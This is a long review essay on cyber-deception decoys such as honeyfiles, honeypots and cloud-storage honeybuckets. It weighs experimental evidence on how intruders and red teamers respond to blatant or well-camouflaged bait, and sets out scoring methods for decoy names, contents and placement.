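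The obviousness of "passwords.txt" as bait is hard to separate from its reputation. Since Yuill and colleagues recommended the name, many specialists have learned to distrust it. A security blog, WhiteHats (2026), warns defenders against putting a "passwords.txt" on the desktop because it "screams 'trap'". Most of the professionals in the study build security products, so they would probably know this. They may have recognised a famous decoy rather than worked out that the file was too good to be true. A private key is equally valuable and almost as obvious, but it is normal to find one on a server, and it is less notorious as bait.

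### The same name in two listings

Most people who marked "passwords.txt" as either a trap or a file to exploit also judged it differently depending on the directory, distrusting it in one listing and wanting it in another. In the first listing, which belonged to a user called Leonard, it received 17 trap marks and 10 exploit marks. Subtracting these from the published totals leaves about three trap marks and nine exploit marks for the other listing.

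Two other decoys show a similar pattern. "customer_list_2010.html" and "SPAM_list.pdf" each received nine trap marks among Leonard's files and about three elsewhere. The researchers do not discuss this difference. Some of it may be due to chance or to how many people saw each listing, although the number of viewers would not explain why the balance of marks shifted so much for "passwords.txt".

Familiarity is a possible explanation. The mandatory tutorial included an example listing with no decoys, and two of its entries have the same names, sizes and dates as entries in Leonard's directory. Participants had therefore probably seen much the same directory before, without a password file in it. Three of them also told the researchers that the screens often looked alike, which encouraged them to remember the differences. Anyone who remembered the earlier listing could spot a decoy as a new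 line, without thinking about its name.

If this is right, some of the suspicion that the study attributes to "passwords.txt" came from how the researchers built the screens. It would also illustrate camouflage, Timmer and colleagues' term for a decoy's fit with its surroundings.

### Comparison with earlier experiments

Kahlhofer and colleagues borrowed many of their decoys from earlier work so they could check whether a questionnaire gives results similar to those of experiments on real systems.

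Three file names came from *Exposing the Lack of Privacy in File Hosting Services*, by Nikiforakis, Balduzzi and colleagues. These services let people share files through secret web addresses, but many used addresses that were easy to guess. To find out whether anyone was exploiting this, the researchers uploaded files that seemed to contain stolen data and gave the addresses to nobody. Each file was designed to contact the researchers' server when opened. In one month, they recorded 275 accesses from more than 80 IP addresses.

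| File name | Share of download attempts on hosting sites | Would exploit in *Honeyquest* |
|---|---|---|
| card3rz_reg_details.html | 22% | 51% |
| customer_list_2010.html | 9% | 43% |
| SPAM_list.pdf | 5% | 17% |

The three names fall in the same order in both studies. This is encouraging because the people on the hosting sites were real snoopers who had received no warning, but it is not strong evidence, since the orders would match by chance one time in six.

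Lack of interest seems to explain the spam list's last place better than suspicion does. In the questionnaire, people took the spam list for a trap about as often as the customer list (21 and 23 per cent), but they were much less likely to want the spam list.

The second comparison is less convincing. Rowe and colleagues had shown 14 people pairs of directory listings, one genuine and one fake, and asked which was more likely to come from a real system. They chose correctly 53.6 per cent of the time. *Honeyquest* used one of these pairs, and participants marked traps in 26 per cent of answers to the fake listing and 11 per cent of answers to the genuine one. Kahlhofer and colleagues present both results as signs that people are good at recognising obvious traps. But 53.6 per cent is barely better than chance, and by Bowen and colleagues' test the fake listings would be almost perfect decoys.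 The difference in *Honeyquest* does suggest that people can recognise the fake listing, but the margins of error overlap.

In a hacking contest run by Sahin and colleagues, 53 and 61 per cent of participants considered two fake cookies (small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser) deceptive, compared with only 7 per cent for a fake parameter in a web address. In the questionnaire, the cookie also looked more suspicious than the parameter, but the figures were lower, at 15 per cent and zero. A questionnaire may therefore be useful for ranking decoys, but its percentages are a poor guide to how many intruders would recognise one.

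### Drawing attention away from real weaknesses

A decoy may also protect a system by distracting intruders from a real weakness. To test this, the researchers showed the same participants two versions of a screen containing a real weakness, one with a decoy added and one without. Across 216 pairs of answers, participants marked the real weakness for exploitation 87 times without the decoy and 68 times with it, a reduction of 22 per cent.

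In 28 pairs, the participant marked the weakness only when the decoy was absent, and in nine pairs only when it was present. A split this uneven would have been very unlikely if the decoy had made no difference. Only two of the five kinds of decoy tested had a clear effect individually. A header that seemed to reveal the address of an internal service reduced marks on the real weakness by 32 per cent, and the fake developer token reduced them by 27 per cent.

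The header had the larger effect even though it was less attractive, drawing exploit marks in 30 per cent of answers compared with 55 per cent for the token. There are too few pairs to read much into the order of the two effects, but a decoy evidently does not have to be the most tempting thing on the screen to distract people.

The extra line may not have needed to be a decoy to draw marks away from the weakness. The tutorial had asked participants for their next move rather than a complete list of possible moves, and they placed only 1.8 marks per answer on average, so any interesting line might have had the same effect. A version of each screen with a harmless but eye-catching line added would have helped to settle this. A real intruder can also return to the weakness after trying the decoy, whereas participants answered each screen only once.

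### What the questionnaire could not capture

The participants expected traps because the consent form warned them that some apparent vulnerabilities were traps, and the tutorial taught them how to mark one. Decoys appeared on about 41 per cent of the screens but made up only 3.6 per cent of all the lines. Some participants suspected far more, and said afterwards that they "thought every single query has a lot of traps in it" or that it was better to mark too much than too little. In the Bayesian model, these participants have a very high prior expectation of traps, so they probably found "passwords.txt" more suspicious than an unprepared intruder would.

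The marks also had no consequences, whereas a real attacker who exploits a decoy could lose access to a network they spent weeks breaking into, and one who avoids a genuine file misses out on its contents. With nothing at stake, people may take more risks, but they may also be quicker to call something a trap, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Four participants said they felt an urge to get the answers right, even though they knew the researchers were not scoring them. That might have made them more suspicious than an intruder in a hurry.

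The specialists also had little context. One participant wanted to know what kind of server the files were on, which an intruder would normally know. The questionnaire gave everyone the same bare list of files, so nobody could judge whether a password file suited the organisation.

Many of the individual results are based on very few answers. For a decoy with about forty answers, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way. This understates the error, because the calculation treats every answer as independent, although the same 47 people gave all of them. The overall figures of 37 and 15 per cent are much more reliable than the ranking of any two file names.

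Later work has not filled these gaps. Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026) conclude in *Beyond Guesswork* that methods for measuring how well deception works remain underdeveloped. Researchers have since given the questionnaire to language models. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes a study of 21 models, and *Rouxii* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without a warning about traps.

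The newest data on human attackers come from a programme run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. In late 2024, people with some security experience completed a questionnaire that simulated a cyberattack (IARPA, 2025). It was designed to study biases in their choices rather than to compare kinds of bait. Another IARPA experiment, in spring 2025, is more relevant to suspicion. It gave experienced red teamers, professionals who attack systems to test them, a realistic hacking task with defences meant to exploit base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging what it means. An intruder with this bias might distrust a harmless oddity or trust a familiar-looking decoy, whatever the true share of decoys on the network.

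## What intruders did with bait on working systems

The specialists who answered *Honeyquest* only said what they would do. Other researchers have planted decoys on working computers and watched what people did with them. Even blatant bait worked well in these studies, and most people took some within minutes.

### Visitors with a leaked password

Bowen and colleagues, who defined the properties of a good decoy, also tested decoys of their own. They set up Linux honeypots on a university network, with home directories for three invented users. To make the accounts look used, they added real personal files with the names changed. They then added decoys called "stolen passwords", "credit card", "private data" and "Gmail AccountInfo". Some contained logins for Gmail and university accounts that the researchers were monitoring.

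To attract intruders to the honeypots, the researchers first gave some accounts the usernames and passwords that automated attacks guess most often. This attracted people who only wanted to add the machines to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The researchers then posted a machine's name, a username and a password on busy web forums and chat channels, in messages worded to look like a novice's mistake.

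Twenty people logged in during the first week, judging by their IP addresses. Almost all of them viewed decoys among their first few files. Five set off an alarm by using what they found. The researchers recorded three attempts to log in to Gmail with details from a decoy and one attempt to use the university login from the "stolen passwords" file. One visitor changed the password of a fake Gmail account.

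This result is weak evidence against the claim that blatant bait puts people off, because the researchers recruited their visitors with an offer that was itself too good to be true, a password posted in public. Anyone who thought it looked like a trap stayed away and went uncounted, so the twenty who came were probably less suspicious than most intruders.

The invitation also made the bait more credible. Someone careless enough to publish a password might well keep a file called "credit card". In terms of Bayes' rule, the visitors had reason to think that r, the frequency of such files among genuine ones, was unusually high on these machines.

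It is also unclear how many of the visitors were really intruders. Bowen and colleagues expected some to be curious people who would look around but never use somebody else's login. The 15 who set off no alarm may therefore have been honest rather than suspicious of the bait. Every decoy the researchers identify had a blatant name, so nobody can tell whether duller names would have done better or worse.

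### Forty people playing data thieves

*Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) describes a more controlled experiment at Columbia University, part of a project with Salvatore Stolfo, who had also worked on the honeypots. Forty computer science students each played an employee with money troubles who had lost a deserved promotion to a colleague. The colleague had gone to lunch and left a computer logged in. Students had 15 minutes to find anything on it that they could turn into money.

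The computer held more than 100,000 files, at least 80 of which contained realistic personal information that a thief could use. The researchers planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys among the files, such as receipts, a budget and medical test results, and tested each number on ten students. A program raised an alarm whenever someone opened, copied or compressed a decoy. The students knew that the researchers were recording them, but not that any of the files were fake.

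All forty students touched at least one decoy within ten minutes, seventeen of them in the first minute and another ten in the second. Ben Salem calculates that if each thief had a 10 per cent chance of avoiding the decoys for ten minutes, the chance of catching all forty would be about 1.5 per cent (0.9^40). The true chance of avoiding them is therefore probably lower than 10 per cent, at least for thieves like these students on a computer like this one.

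The two students who lasted longest had looked elsewhere, and neither seems to have recognized the bait. One was interested in the victim's online banking and first came across a decoy in the browser's bookmarks. The other guessed that anything important would be in the administrator's files.

A decoy's location strongly affected how often students touched it. They touched some of the forty decoys more than 25 times and never touched nine of them. The three most successful were in desktop folders called "Important", "Notes" and "Insurance". One of these was the set of medical results. Although students were looking for money, they were more likely to open it than financial documents stored in less visible places. They found 88 per cent of the decoys they touched by browsing through folders and only 12 per cent with a search tool. Ben Salem concludes that conspicuousness matters more than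 attractiveness.

This is plausible, but the experiment did not cleanly separate the two properties. A folder called "Important" is easy to see, and its name also suggests valuable contents. To separate them, a researcher would have to put the same document in equally visible folders with different names, or move it between more and less visible places.

Ben Salem ranks credibility last among the properties of a decoy. The ranking follows from the fact that opening a honeyfile is enough to set off the alarm, so it does not apply to honeytokens. The students' behaviour did not establish the ranking, since Ben Salem never varied how convincing the documents were.

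Ben Salem also gave three groups of ten people different reasons to be at a computer with 30 decoys on it. Those playing thieves touched an average of nine decoys. Those who needed to borrow the computer for an urgent project touched almost none, and those with no particular reason to use it touched none. Even conspicuous decoys mostly attracted people who were looking for something to steal.

### What more decoys cost

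To find out how often legitimate users set off a decoy by mistake, Ben Salem asked another 52 students to plant decoys on their own computers and use them as usual for about a week. Each group of 13 planted a different number of decoys. The students chose the names and locations themselves, and one called a decoy "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf" because he knew nobody named Sylvia.

| Decoys on each computer | Average touches per thief | Average time until a thief's first touch | Accidental touches by 13 ordinary users |
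|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 3.6 minutes | 2 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 1.2 minutes | 6 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 1.6 minutes | 9 |
| 40 | 9.6 | 1.3 minutes | 24 |

Going from 10 decoys to 20 cut the time to the first alarm by two thirds. Beyond 20, thieves did not trip an alarm any sooner, but ordinary users made more and more mistakes. Ben Salem therefore recommends about 20 decoys for this kind of computer.

Ben Salem also concludes, on weaker evidence, that false alarms grow faster than the number of decoys. With 20 and with 30 decoys, users touched 2.3 per cent of the decoys they had planted, counting each touch separately. With 40 the figure was 4.6 per cent, but one person made nine of the 24 touches. Without that person it would have been 3.1 per cent.

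Media players caused some of the false alarms by opening decoys in the music folder while looking for new songs, even though the owner knew which files were fake. Decoys in the downloads folder also caused many false alarms, but one user set off eight of the nine. Decoys in other places worked much better. In one location, twenty-eight thieves touched a decoy and no ordinary user did so by accident.

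### Decoy storage on the open internet

*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues, 2023) studied real intruders, rather than students acting a part, by planting 232 decoy "buckets" on Amazon's cloud storage service. A bucket is a top-level folder. If its owner has left it public, anyone who knows its name can open it. There is no public list of names, so intruders run programs that guess them or collect them from places where they have leaked.

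In the first experiment, 112 buckets stayed online for six months. Some had names that combined an organisation with an ordinary technical word, such as "teslaproduction", and others had names made of random characters. An average of 195 IP addresses visited each bucket named after a company, compared with 134 for universities and 100 for government bodies. Buckets with random names averaged about one if the researchers had not published the name anywhere, and only six if they had leaked it, for instance on Twitter or in a code repository.

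The difference mainly shows how easily intruders can find a bucket, so it is weak evidence that they prefer plausible bait. Visitors had to guess a bucket's name before they could judge anything about it, and a guessing program will try "teslaproduction" but will almost never guess "q81osr2ba5wnid4g". The difference may also show which organisations intruders want to steal from, since the Tesla buckets received more visits than several buckets with short, easily guessed names.

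The bucket names provide a better test of whether a promise of secrets attracts or repels. Each of eight organisations had six buckets that differed only in the second word of their names. The counts of visiting addresses, summed over all eight, were 1,235 for "public", 1,218 for "private" and 1,190 for "security", so the suggestion of something confidential made almost no difference. "Production" had the highest count, at 1,516.

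"Hidden" did very badly, with 38. Programs do most of the guessing, and the most likely explanation is that few of their word lists include "hidden". A person might well suspect a bucket called "fbihidden", which looks like a joke, but the low figure need not mean that anyone distrusted the name.

Many visitors evidently copied whatever files they found. Every bucket in the first experiment had the same nine files, and Izhikevich and colleagues found no statistically significant preference for any of them. Visitors downloaded a list of clients with fake social security numbers 160 times, a private key 117 times, and an empty "readme" file 112 times.

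The second experiment also measured how many people acted on what they read. The researchers named 120 buckets after large American companies and filled them with encrypted financial records. An unencrypted document, "secure-encryption-ssh-quickstart", gave a username and password for another server that supposedly held the key to the records. That server was a honeypot that let nobody in. The researchers changed the password every hour so they could match each login attempt to an earlier download.

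Visitors from 182 IP addresses downloaded the document, and eight people tried the login, or about one for every 23 addresses. The instructions said to add a three-digit number to the password, and three of the eight tried all thousand possibilities. The drop from downloading the document to trying the login was much bigger than the drop from noticing a file to opening it in Ben Salem's experiment, and it came at the point where visitors had to believe the decoy's contents.

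Suspicion is only one possible reason for the drop. Some downloads were probably automatic, with nobody reading the document. Some visitors were security researchers, for whom using a stranger's password would have been a crime. One visitor emailed to warn the supposed owner and then asked repeatedly for a reward. Employees of one of the companies believed a bucket was real and reported it to Amazon as a leak.

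*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) cites these measurements in support of giving decoy storage a plausible name. Its own decoy is called "corp_finance_archive_2023" and contains a file named "api_keys.txt". The bucket experiments are good evidence that strangers will find and open a plausibly named bucket, but they provide little evidence about an intruder who is already inside a company's account and can compare the decoy with genuine storage next to it. Such an intruder might notice, for example, that no employee ever opens the bucket. Manivannan and Alharthi acknowledge that they did not test this case.

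### Why the bait put so few people off

None of these experiments gave people much reason to avoid a decoy. In the Bayesian example, the intruder who thought "passwords.txt" was probably a trap left it alone because the loss from an alarm would be half the value of the file if genuine. If the loss had been less than about a fifth of that value, the same intruder would have opened the file.

Ben Salem's students had nothing to lose by setting off an alarm. They were playing a role for 15 minutes, and their only task was to find valuable files. Visitors to the honeypots and the cloud buckets risked little more, since they had got in with almost no effort and could hide their identity. They might have lost access to a machine that a stranger had given them, or to one bucket among thousands.

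The students had also not been thinking about decoys. One tried to shield the monitor with his body, and others cleared the browser's history or occasionally visited a news site to look innocent. They did this because they feared leaving traces or the colleague coming back, not because they suspected the files. Stoll's intruder behaved in much the same way.

The experiment also recorded a success if a student opened a receipt, found it odd and closed it. *Honeyquest* would have counted the same reaction as a failure if the person had marked the file as a trap based on its name.

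The results are therefore compatible with the trade-off but do not support it. They show that it need not matter much in practice. Against intruders who have never thought of decoys and have little to lose, a defender can concentrate on putting bait where they will see it.

### Red teams who expected deception

Intruders could behave differently when they know there may be traps. The Tularosa study tested this directly in an experiment with professional red teamers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of the 139 participants.

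Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. They played a hacking group that had gained a foothold, with instructions to find out as much as possible without spoiling later operations. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoy machines. These answered scans much as real machines do, but every attack on them failed. Some were copies of real machines, and others appeared to have extra weaknesses.

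Regardless of whether participants faced decoys, the researchers told about half of them, "There may be deception on the network." This produced four groups: decoys and a warning, decoys only, a warning only, and neither. The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and asked participants to report their findings as they worked.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
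|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who copied out valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

(EternalBlue is a well-known method of breaking into Windows machines, and the researchers had left several machines open to it.)

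The participants who had both decoys and a warning got the least done on all three measures. They reported 77 per cent fewer successes than the group with neither. Most of that difference came from the decoys, since adding the warning only lowered the average number of successes from 2.3 to 1.9. The warning seems to have made a bigger difference to the EternalBlue attacks, although the significant contrast there was with the group with neither.

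Decoys also drew effort away from real machines. Participants on networks with decoys typed an average of 22.8 commands that named a real machine, compared with 32.0 on networks without them. Decoys appeared in more than half of their commands that named a machine. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

The averages make the effects look more dependable than they are, because individual participants varied widely. The paper does not give standardised effect sizes, but a rough estimate from its test statistics is that the presence of decoys accounts for only about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in how participants ranked on successful attacks, EternalBlue attacks and commands to real machines. Some of the published p-values also do not match the test statistics. For commands to real machines, the paper gives a value below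 0.01, but the statistic implies about 0.03. Results near the usual threshold of 0.05 also call for some caution because the study tested so many measures.

A warning without any decoys had no statistically significant effect. The averages in the table fall, for example from 8.4 successes to 4.8, but this could be chance. Some participants in this group were still convinced that the network contained deception. One wrote, "This network was filled with deception."

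### What the warning changed

If confirmation bias helps decoys, as Walter and colleagues argue, people without a warning should keep attacking a decoy even when every attack fails. Some results from the Tularosa study fit this prediction. Screen recordings of the unwarned group with decoys contained 3,015 messages reporting a failed EternalBlue attack, compared with about 1,100 for each of the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, and a few very persistent people could have produced it. But in earlier pilot studies, unwarned participants doubted their tools and their own skill before they doubted the network.

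The warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after an average of 11.7 minutes, compared with 20.6 minutes for the unwarned. They also aimed their main attack tool at more decoys, an average of 3.4 compared with 1.7. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague warning made people go looking for the deception. One participant admitted to probably wasting a lot of time on this. In a pilot study, a warning that specifically mentioned decoy machines slowed people down at the start instead.

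But the warning did make participants less likely to try to log in to a decoy. Of the 30 unwarned participants who faced decoys, 22 tried at least once, either by hand or through an attack tool, compared with 11 of the 30 warned participants. This is one of the clearest effects of the warning in the study, and honeytokens depend on this kind of action.

The researchers have given two explanations for why warned participants made fewer login attempts. In an earlier doctoral thesis on the same data, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, Ferguson-Walter (2020) suspected that they backed away from anything that looked like a trap. The later paper reports no evidence of deliberate avoidance, because the warned group kept touching decoys all day, and explains the difference by saying that they had not got as far. Both could be true, since someone can scan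 a suspicious machine with little effort and still hesitate to log in to it.

Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, writing, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." The warning made participants more suspicious but not much better at telling real machines from decoys.

### When suspicion helps the defender

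An intruder who recognises a decoy and leaves it alone sets off no alarm, but learns that the defender plants decoys and so has reason to suspect every other object on the network.

The Bayesian example shows how large this effect can be. An intruder who thinks decoys are very rare would open "passwords.txt". If the same intruder first finds an obvious trap, and now thinks that one file in twenty is a decoy, they will leave "passwords.txt" alone. The obvious trap therefore protects the file even if it is genuine and contains passwords that a careless employee wrote down.

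In the pilot studies that Ferguson-Walter describes, red teams talked aloud as they worked on a real organisation's network. After a warning, some of them took a machine's apparent weaknesses as a sign that it was a decoy. One red teamer could not find a username in the list he had built up and decided that the machine it belonged to was a superb fake, though both the machine and the username were real. Others became suspicious of a surname without vowels, or of a scan that returned "unknown", as scans of genuine machines often do.

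Although their instructions were to steal data, these teams also spent much of their time sorting machines into real and fake, using clues such as fonts and connection times. They did this even in the pilot study that had no decoys. One member said afterwards that "we actually spent time comparing them" when the team could have gone for the most interesting machines.

Blatant bait might therefore be useful even when intruders do not fall for it. A "passwords.txt" that nobody believes is real would work as a warning sign, and the defender would only have to create the file. It could protect genuine weaknesses that the defender does not know about, because those tend to look too good to be true as well.

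Suspicion can also make intruders easier to detect. In the thesis, Ferguson-Walter ran the recorded Tularosa traffic through ordinary intrusion-detection software. Participants with neither decoys nor a warning would have set off an average of 550 alerts, compared with 1,138 for those with both. The suspicious participants set off more alerts because they probed so many machines. A real intruder who fears discovery might well reduce their activity instead.

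However, suspicion also spreads to the defender's better decoys. In the example, an intruder who has seen through "passwords.txt" is less likely to open a fake configuration backup or try a fake password. A defender who mainly wants to keep intruders away from genuine files may accept this, but the obvious trap could ruin the rest of the scheme for one who wants to catch intruders, or to study them for months as Stoll did.

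It is uncertain how far this applies to real attacks. The Tularosa study raised suspicion with a sentence in the instructions and did not compare more and less tempting decoys. An intruder who works out from an implausible file name that there are traps may react differently from one who learns it from the organisers. The participants were also at work for the day and had to keep attacking the same network. Real intruders can give up and try another company, which would suit the defender, or come back later with a better idea of what to avoid.

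## How to calibrate a lure

To make intruders more likely to take the bait, a defender can change a decoy's name, contents and location, the number of decoys, the effort they require and the material around them. These changes should make the decoy more valuable to the intruder or lower d/r, which measures how much more common such objects are among decoys than among genuine files. But the decoy must be where intruders will find it and, ideally, where staff will not.

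### Names that fit the folder

The easiest way to lower d/r is to copy the names that real users give their files. In *Bait and Snitch*, Voris and colleagues describe a tool that does this automatically. It picks a real file in the folder and names the decoy after it, adding "-final", "-updated" or a date. A decoy based on "company_employees.pdf" might be called "company_employees-010412.pdf". The tool can also change the punctuation of a ready-made decoy name to match the folder. Where most names use underscores, "alice-taxes-33.pdf" becomes "alice_taxes_33.pdf".

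The tool gives a "-final" file a creation date up to 48 hours later than the newest document's in the folder, so it appears first when an intruder sorts the files by newest date. This makes the decoy more attractive as well as more credible, because thieves often want the latest version. The decoy moves down the list as staff save newer files, so someone has to keep updating its date.

A decoy name copied from a real file is only as tempting as the original name. A decoy named after the lunch rota is credible, but hardly anyone will steal it. If the name is a close copy, the file's owner can also mistake the decoy for the real file. Voris and colleagues did not test their decoy names on intruders.

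Timmer and colleagues put a number on how well a name fits. They use a program called fastText to turn each file name into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar names point in similar directions. If g is the vector of the decoy's name and m is the average vector of the real names in the folder, the camouflage score is

C = 1 − (g · m) / (‖g‖ ‖m‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A name whose vector points the same way as the average scores 0, and a higher score means a worse fit. If each vector had only two numbers, a decoy at (3, 4) in a folder with an average of (4, 3) would score 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

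Many folders hold several kinds of file, and a name can lie close to the average without resembling any of them. A variant of the score therefore sorts the real names into clusters and measures the distance to the centre of the nearest one. Timmer and colleagues give the example of a folder with five spreadsheets named "data1.xls" to "data5.xls", four analysis scripts and three versions of a report. They compare two possible decoys:

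| Decoy name | Distance from folder average | Distance from nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| data6.xls | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| wedding_invites.xls | 0.207 | 0.173 |

A larger test used 5,000 folders from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared the names in each folder with a name from someone else's project. After the scores were rescaled within each folder, the median was 0.21 for the real names and 1.0 for the outside names. The cluster version did about as well, with medians of 0.23 and 1.0.

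The test was easy because names picked at random from another project are not designed to fit in. The real names also had an advantage because they contributed to the average. No person judged the names, so the test does not establish how low a score must be before an intruder stops noticing the decoy.

### Contents that match what the intruder came for

If an intruder uses a search engine that looks through files' text and shows extracts, a decoy's contents matter before anyone opens it. Timmer, Liebowitz and colleagues (2022) propose an enticement score for this situation in *TSM*. The score measures how closely a honeyfile's words match the main topics of the real documents, assuming that an intruder who breaks into a document archive wants the kind of material it holds.

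A topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, first extracts a list of topic words from the real files. The score then compares every word in the honeyfile with every topic word. The similarity of two words is s = (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the angle between their vectors, so it runs from 0 to 1. With N words in the honeyfile and T topic words, the enticement score is

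E = (sum of all s that are at least δ) / (N × T)

The threshold δ removes weak resemblances. In the researchers' tests, 0.9 worked well.

For example, suppose that the topic words of a customs archive are "tariff" and "goods", and that a very short honeyfile contains "tariff", "import" and "picnic". The similarities, which are invented, might be:

| Honeyfile word | Similarity to "tariff" | Similarity to "goods" |
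|---|---|---|
| tariff | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| import | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| picnic | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Three of the six values reach 0.9 and add up to 2.83, so E is 2.83/6, or 0.47. A honeyfile entirely about picnics, with every similarity at 0.55, would score 0. Without the threshold, the two files would score 0.80 and 0.55, which separates them much less clearly.

Timmer and colleagues tested the score on 498 computer-generated honeyfiles imitating Australian customs notices or academic papers on theatre, computer architecture or plants. With the threshold, honeyfiles scored higher against real documents on their own subject than against real documents on the other subjects. Another 160 files of dummy Latin text scored about zero. Using the fifty most common words in the real files worked about as well as using a topic model.

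These results show that the score detects a shared subject, but not that people want high-scoring files more. The researchers planned to test that with human participants.

A decoy can score well for enticement and badly for camouflage, or the reverse. Suppose a thief searches a law firm's archive for merger contracts. A fake merger contract in a folder of holiday photographs would score well for enticement because it matches the topics of the search results, but its name would stand out from the others in the folder. Moving it to the contracts folder would fix the camouflage, but the thief might then open any of a hundred genuine contracts instead. A file named "data6.xls" can be well camouflaged in its folder even if it contains nothing worth stealing.

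Both scores also rise when a decoy resembles genuine files, so neither measures the appeal of a file that stands out. A list of passwords in the customs archive would score low on both, yet an intruder who wants access to other machines might open it first. Timmer and colleagues accept that making a decoy blend in conflicts with making it noticeable.

A near-copy of a secret document would be very convincing, but it would also reveal the secret. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, address this by keeping a real document's structure and replacing its key terms with related words. They asked students of medicine and computer science to judge whether medical and patent texts were authentic. The fakes averaged 0.503 and 0.528 in the two collections, where 1 means everyone judged them authentic.

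Li and colleagues take scores near one half as a sign that readers cannot tell the fakes from real documents, as in Bowen and colleagues' test. But judges in that test chose between a fake and a genuine document, whereas these students rated files one by one. If the students had accepted 90 per cent of the genuine files, a score of 50 per cent would mean that the fakes were easy to recognise, and Li and colleagues report no score for the genuine files. The program also produces several versions of each fake and keeps the one with the highest "readability" score, but its formulas give harder text a higher score, so it selects the most difficult version. This may do little harm in a patent but would look odd in an email.

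### Where to put decoys, and how many

Moving a decoy onto the intruder's route makes it more conspicuous without changing what it appears to contain. Voris and colleagues built a tool that finds the ten folders with the most recently opened documents and the ten with the most documents, then places decoys first in folders on both lists. Ben Salem's experiment supports this approach, since students playing thieves mostly touched the decoys in prominent places.

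However, staff also use busy folders, so this placement can produce false alarms. Timmer and colleagues suggest changing what triggers the alarm. A law firm could place a fake contract among real ones and raise an alarm only when someone emails it outside the firm, which should never happen for an innocent reason. Lawyers could then open the file by accident without triggering the alarm. But the warning would come later, and there would be none if the thief read the file on screen or took it out another way.

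In a large archive, an intruder may find files by searching. Timmer and colleagues argue that Ben Salem's finding about location applies mainly to people browsing a desktop computer, and that a honeyfile's text matters more where people search. The defender then has to put likely search terms in the file, which makes it both easier to find and more attractive.

Adding decoys raises the chance that an intruder comes across one, but Ben Salem recommended stopping at about 20 on a personal computer to limit false alarms. More decoys also give a wary intruder more chances to recognise one and learn from it.

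The more alike the decoys are, the more an intruder learns from identifying one. Voris and colleagues propose a strict standard for variety. Even after learning which of the files seen so far were decoys, an intruder should do no better than a coin toss at recognising the next one. If a third of a company's decoys end in "-final" or "-updated", but only one genuine file in a hundred does, an intruder who spots the pattern can multiply by about 33 the odds that a file with either ending is a decoy.

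The tool picks at random among its three naming methods, which makes the pattern less obvious. It can also put decoys in new folders of their own, where the owner can easily avoid them. But a folder that holds only decoys has less variety, and an intruder who recognises one decoy has reason to distrust the whole folder.

### Making the intruder work

A defender can make a decoy harder to reach by hiding it deeper, restricting who may read it, or splitting it so that an intruder must combine two finds. The contents keep their value, but fewer intruders reach them. The decoy becomes more credible if owners protect real assets of this kind more often than defenders protect decoys.

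In the "passwords.txt" example, the name multiplies the odds of a trap by 100 for the intruder who expects one file in twenty to be a decoy. Suppose genuine owners lock 60 per cent of their password files, while defenders lock only 20 per cent of their fake ones so that intruders can reach them. Finding the file locked then cuts the odds of a trap to a third (20/60), and finding it open doubles them (80/40).

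| | Open file | Locked file |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fake password files | 80% | 20% |
| Share of genuine password files | 40% | 60% |
| Intruder's suspicion | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Expected value of taking it | −3.7 | +0.4 |

The lock makes a file that this intruder would otherwise avoid just worth taking, as long as the effort of getting past it is less than 0.4. An intruder who has never thought of decoys would have taken the open file anyway, so the lock can only reduce the defender's chance of catching them. Requiring effort therefore makes sense for bait aimed at wary, persistent intruders. The advantage would shrink if defenders started locking most of their decoys.

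There is little evidence on how putting an obstacle in front of a decoy changes its effect. Stoll's intruder read memos that only a system manager could open, and three visitors to the decoy storage buckets tried a thousand versions of a password. These cases show that some people will make an effort to reach bait, but neither study compared the same decoy with and without an obstacle.

*Lost in Translation*, by Voris, Boggs and Stolfo, proposes writing decoy documents in a foreign language that nobody at the company uses for work, while leaving tempting company names and technical terms in English. Staff can tell at a glance that the file is not theirs, but a thief has to copy the text elsewhere to translate it, which gives the defender a clearer sign of theft.

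The researchers machine-translated extracts from five web articles through up to five languages to test how hard the text would be to trace to its source and whether it would still make sense. Two of the articles dropped out of Google's results after a single translation, but one about a famous computer worm stayed in the top ten throughout. A Hebrew expert rated the translations' intelligibility at an average of 5 out of 10 after one or two steps and 4 after three.

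Voris and colleagues did not test the documents on intruders, who might ignore a file they cannot read. Foreign-language files are also rare in most offices, so one can look odd unless, for example, its supposed owner speaks the language. Translating a file also takes a thief much less effort now than when Voris and colleagues proposed the idea.

### A find that looks accidental

*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a 1981 CIA research paper, collects rules of thumb drawn largely from wartime experience. One rule is to place false material with great care, because people examine an apparent windfall closely and often disbelieve it. The paper adds that genuine leaks often happen in improbable ways. The Mechelen crash and the Cicero affair were both improbable leaks of genuine material, and both met with suspicion.

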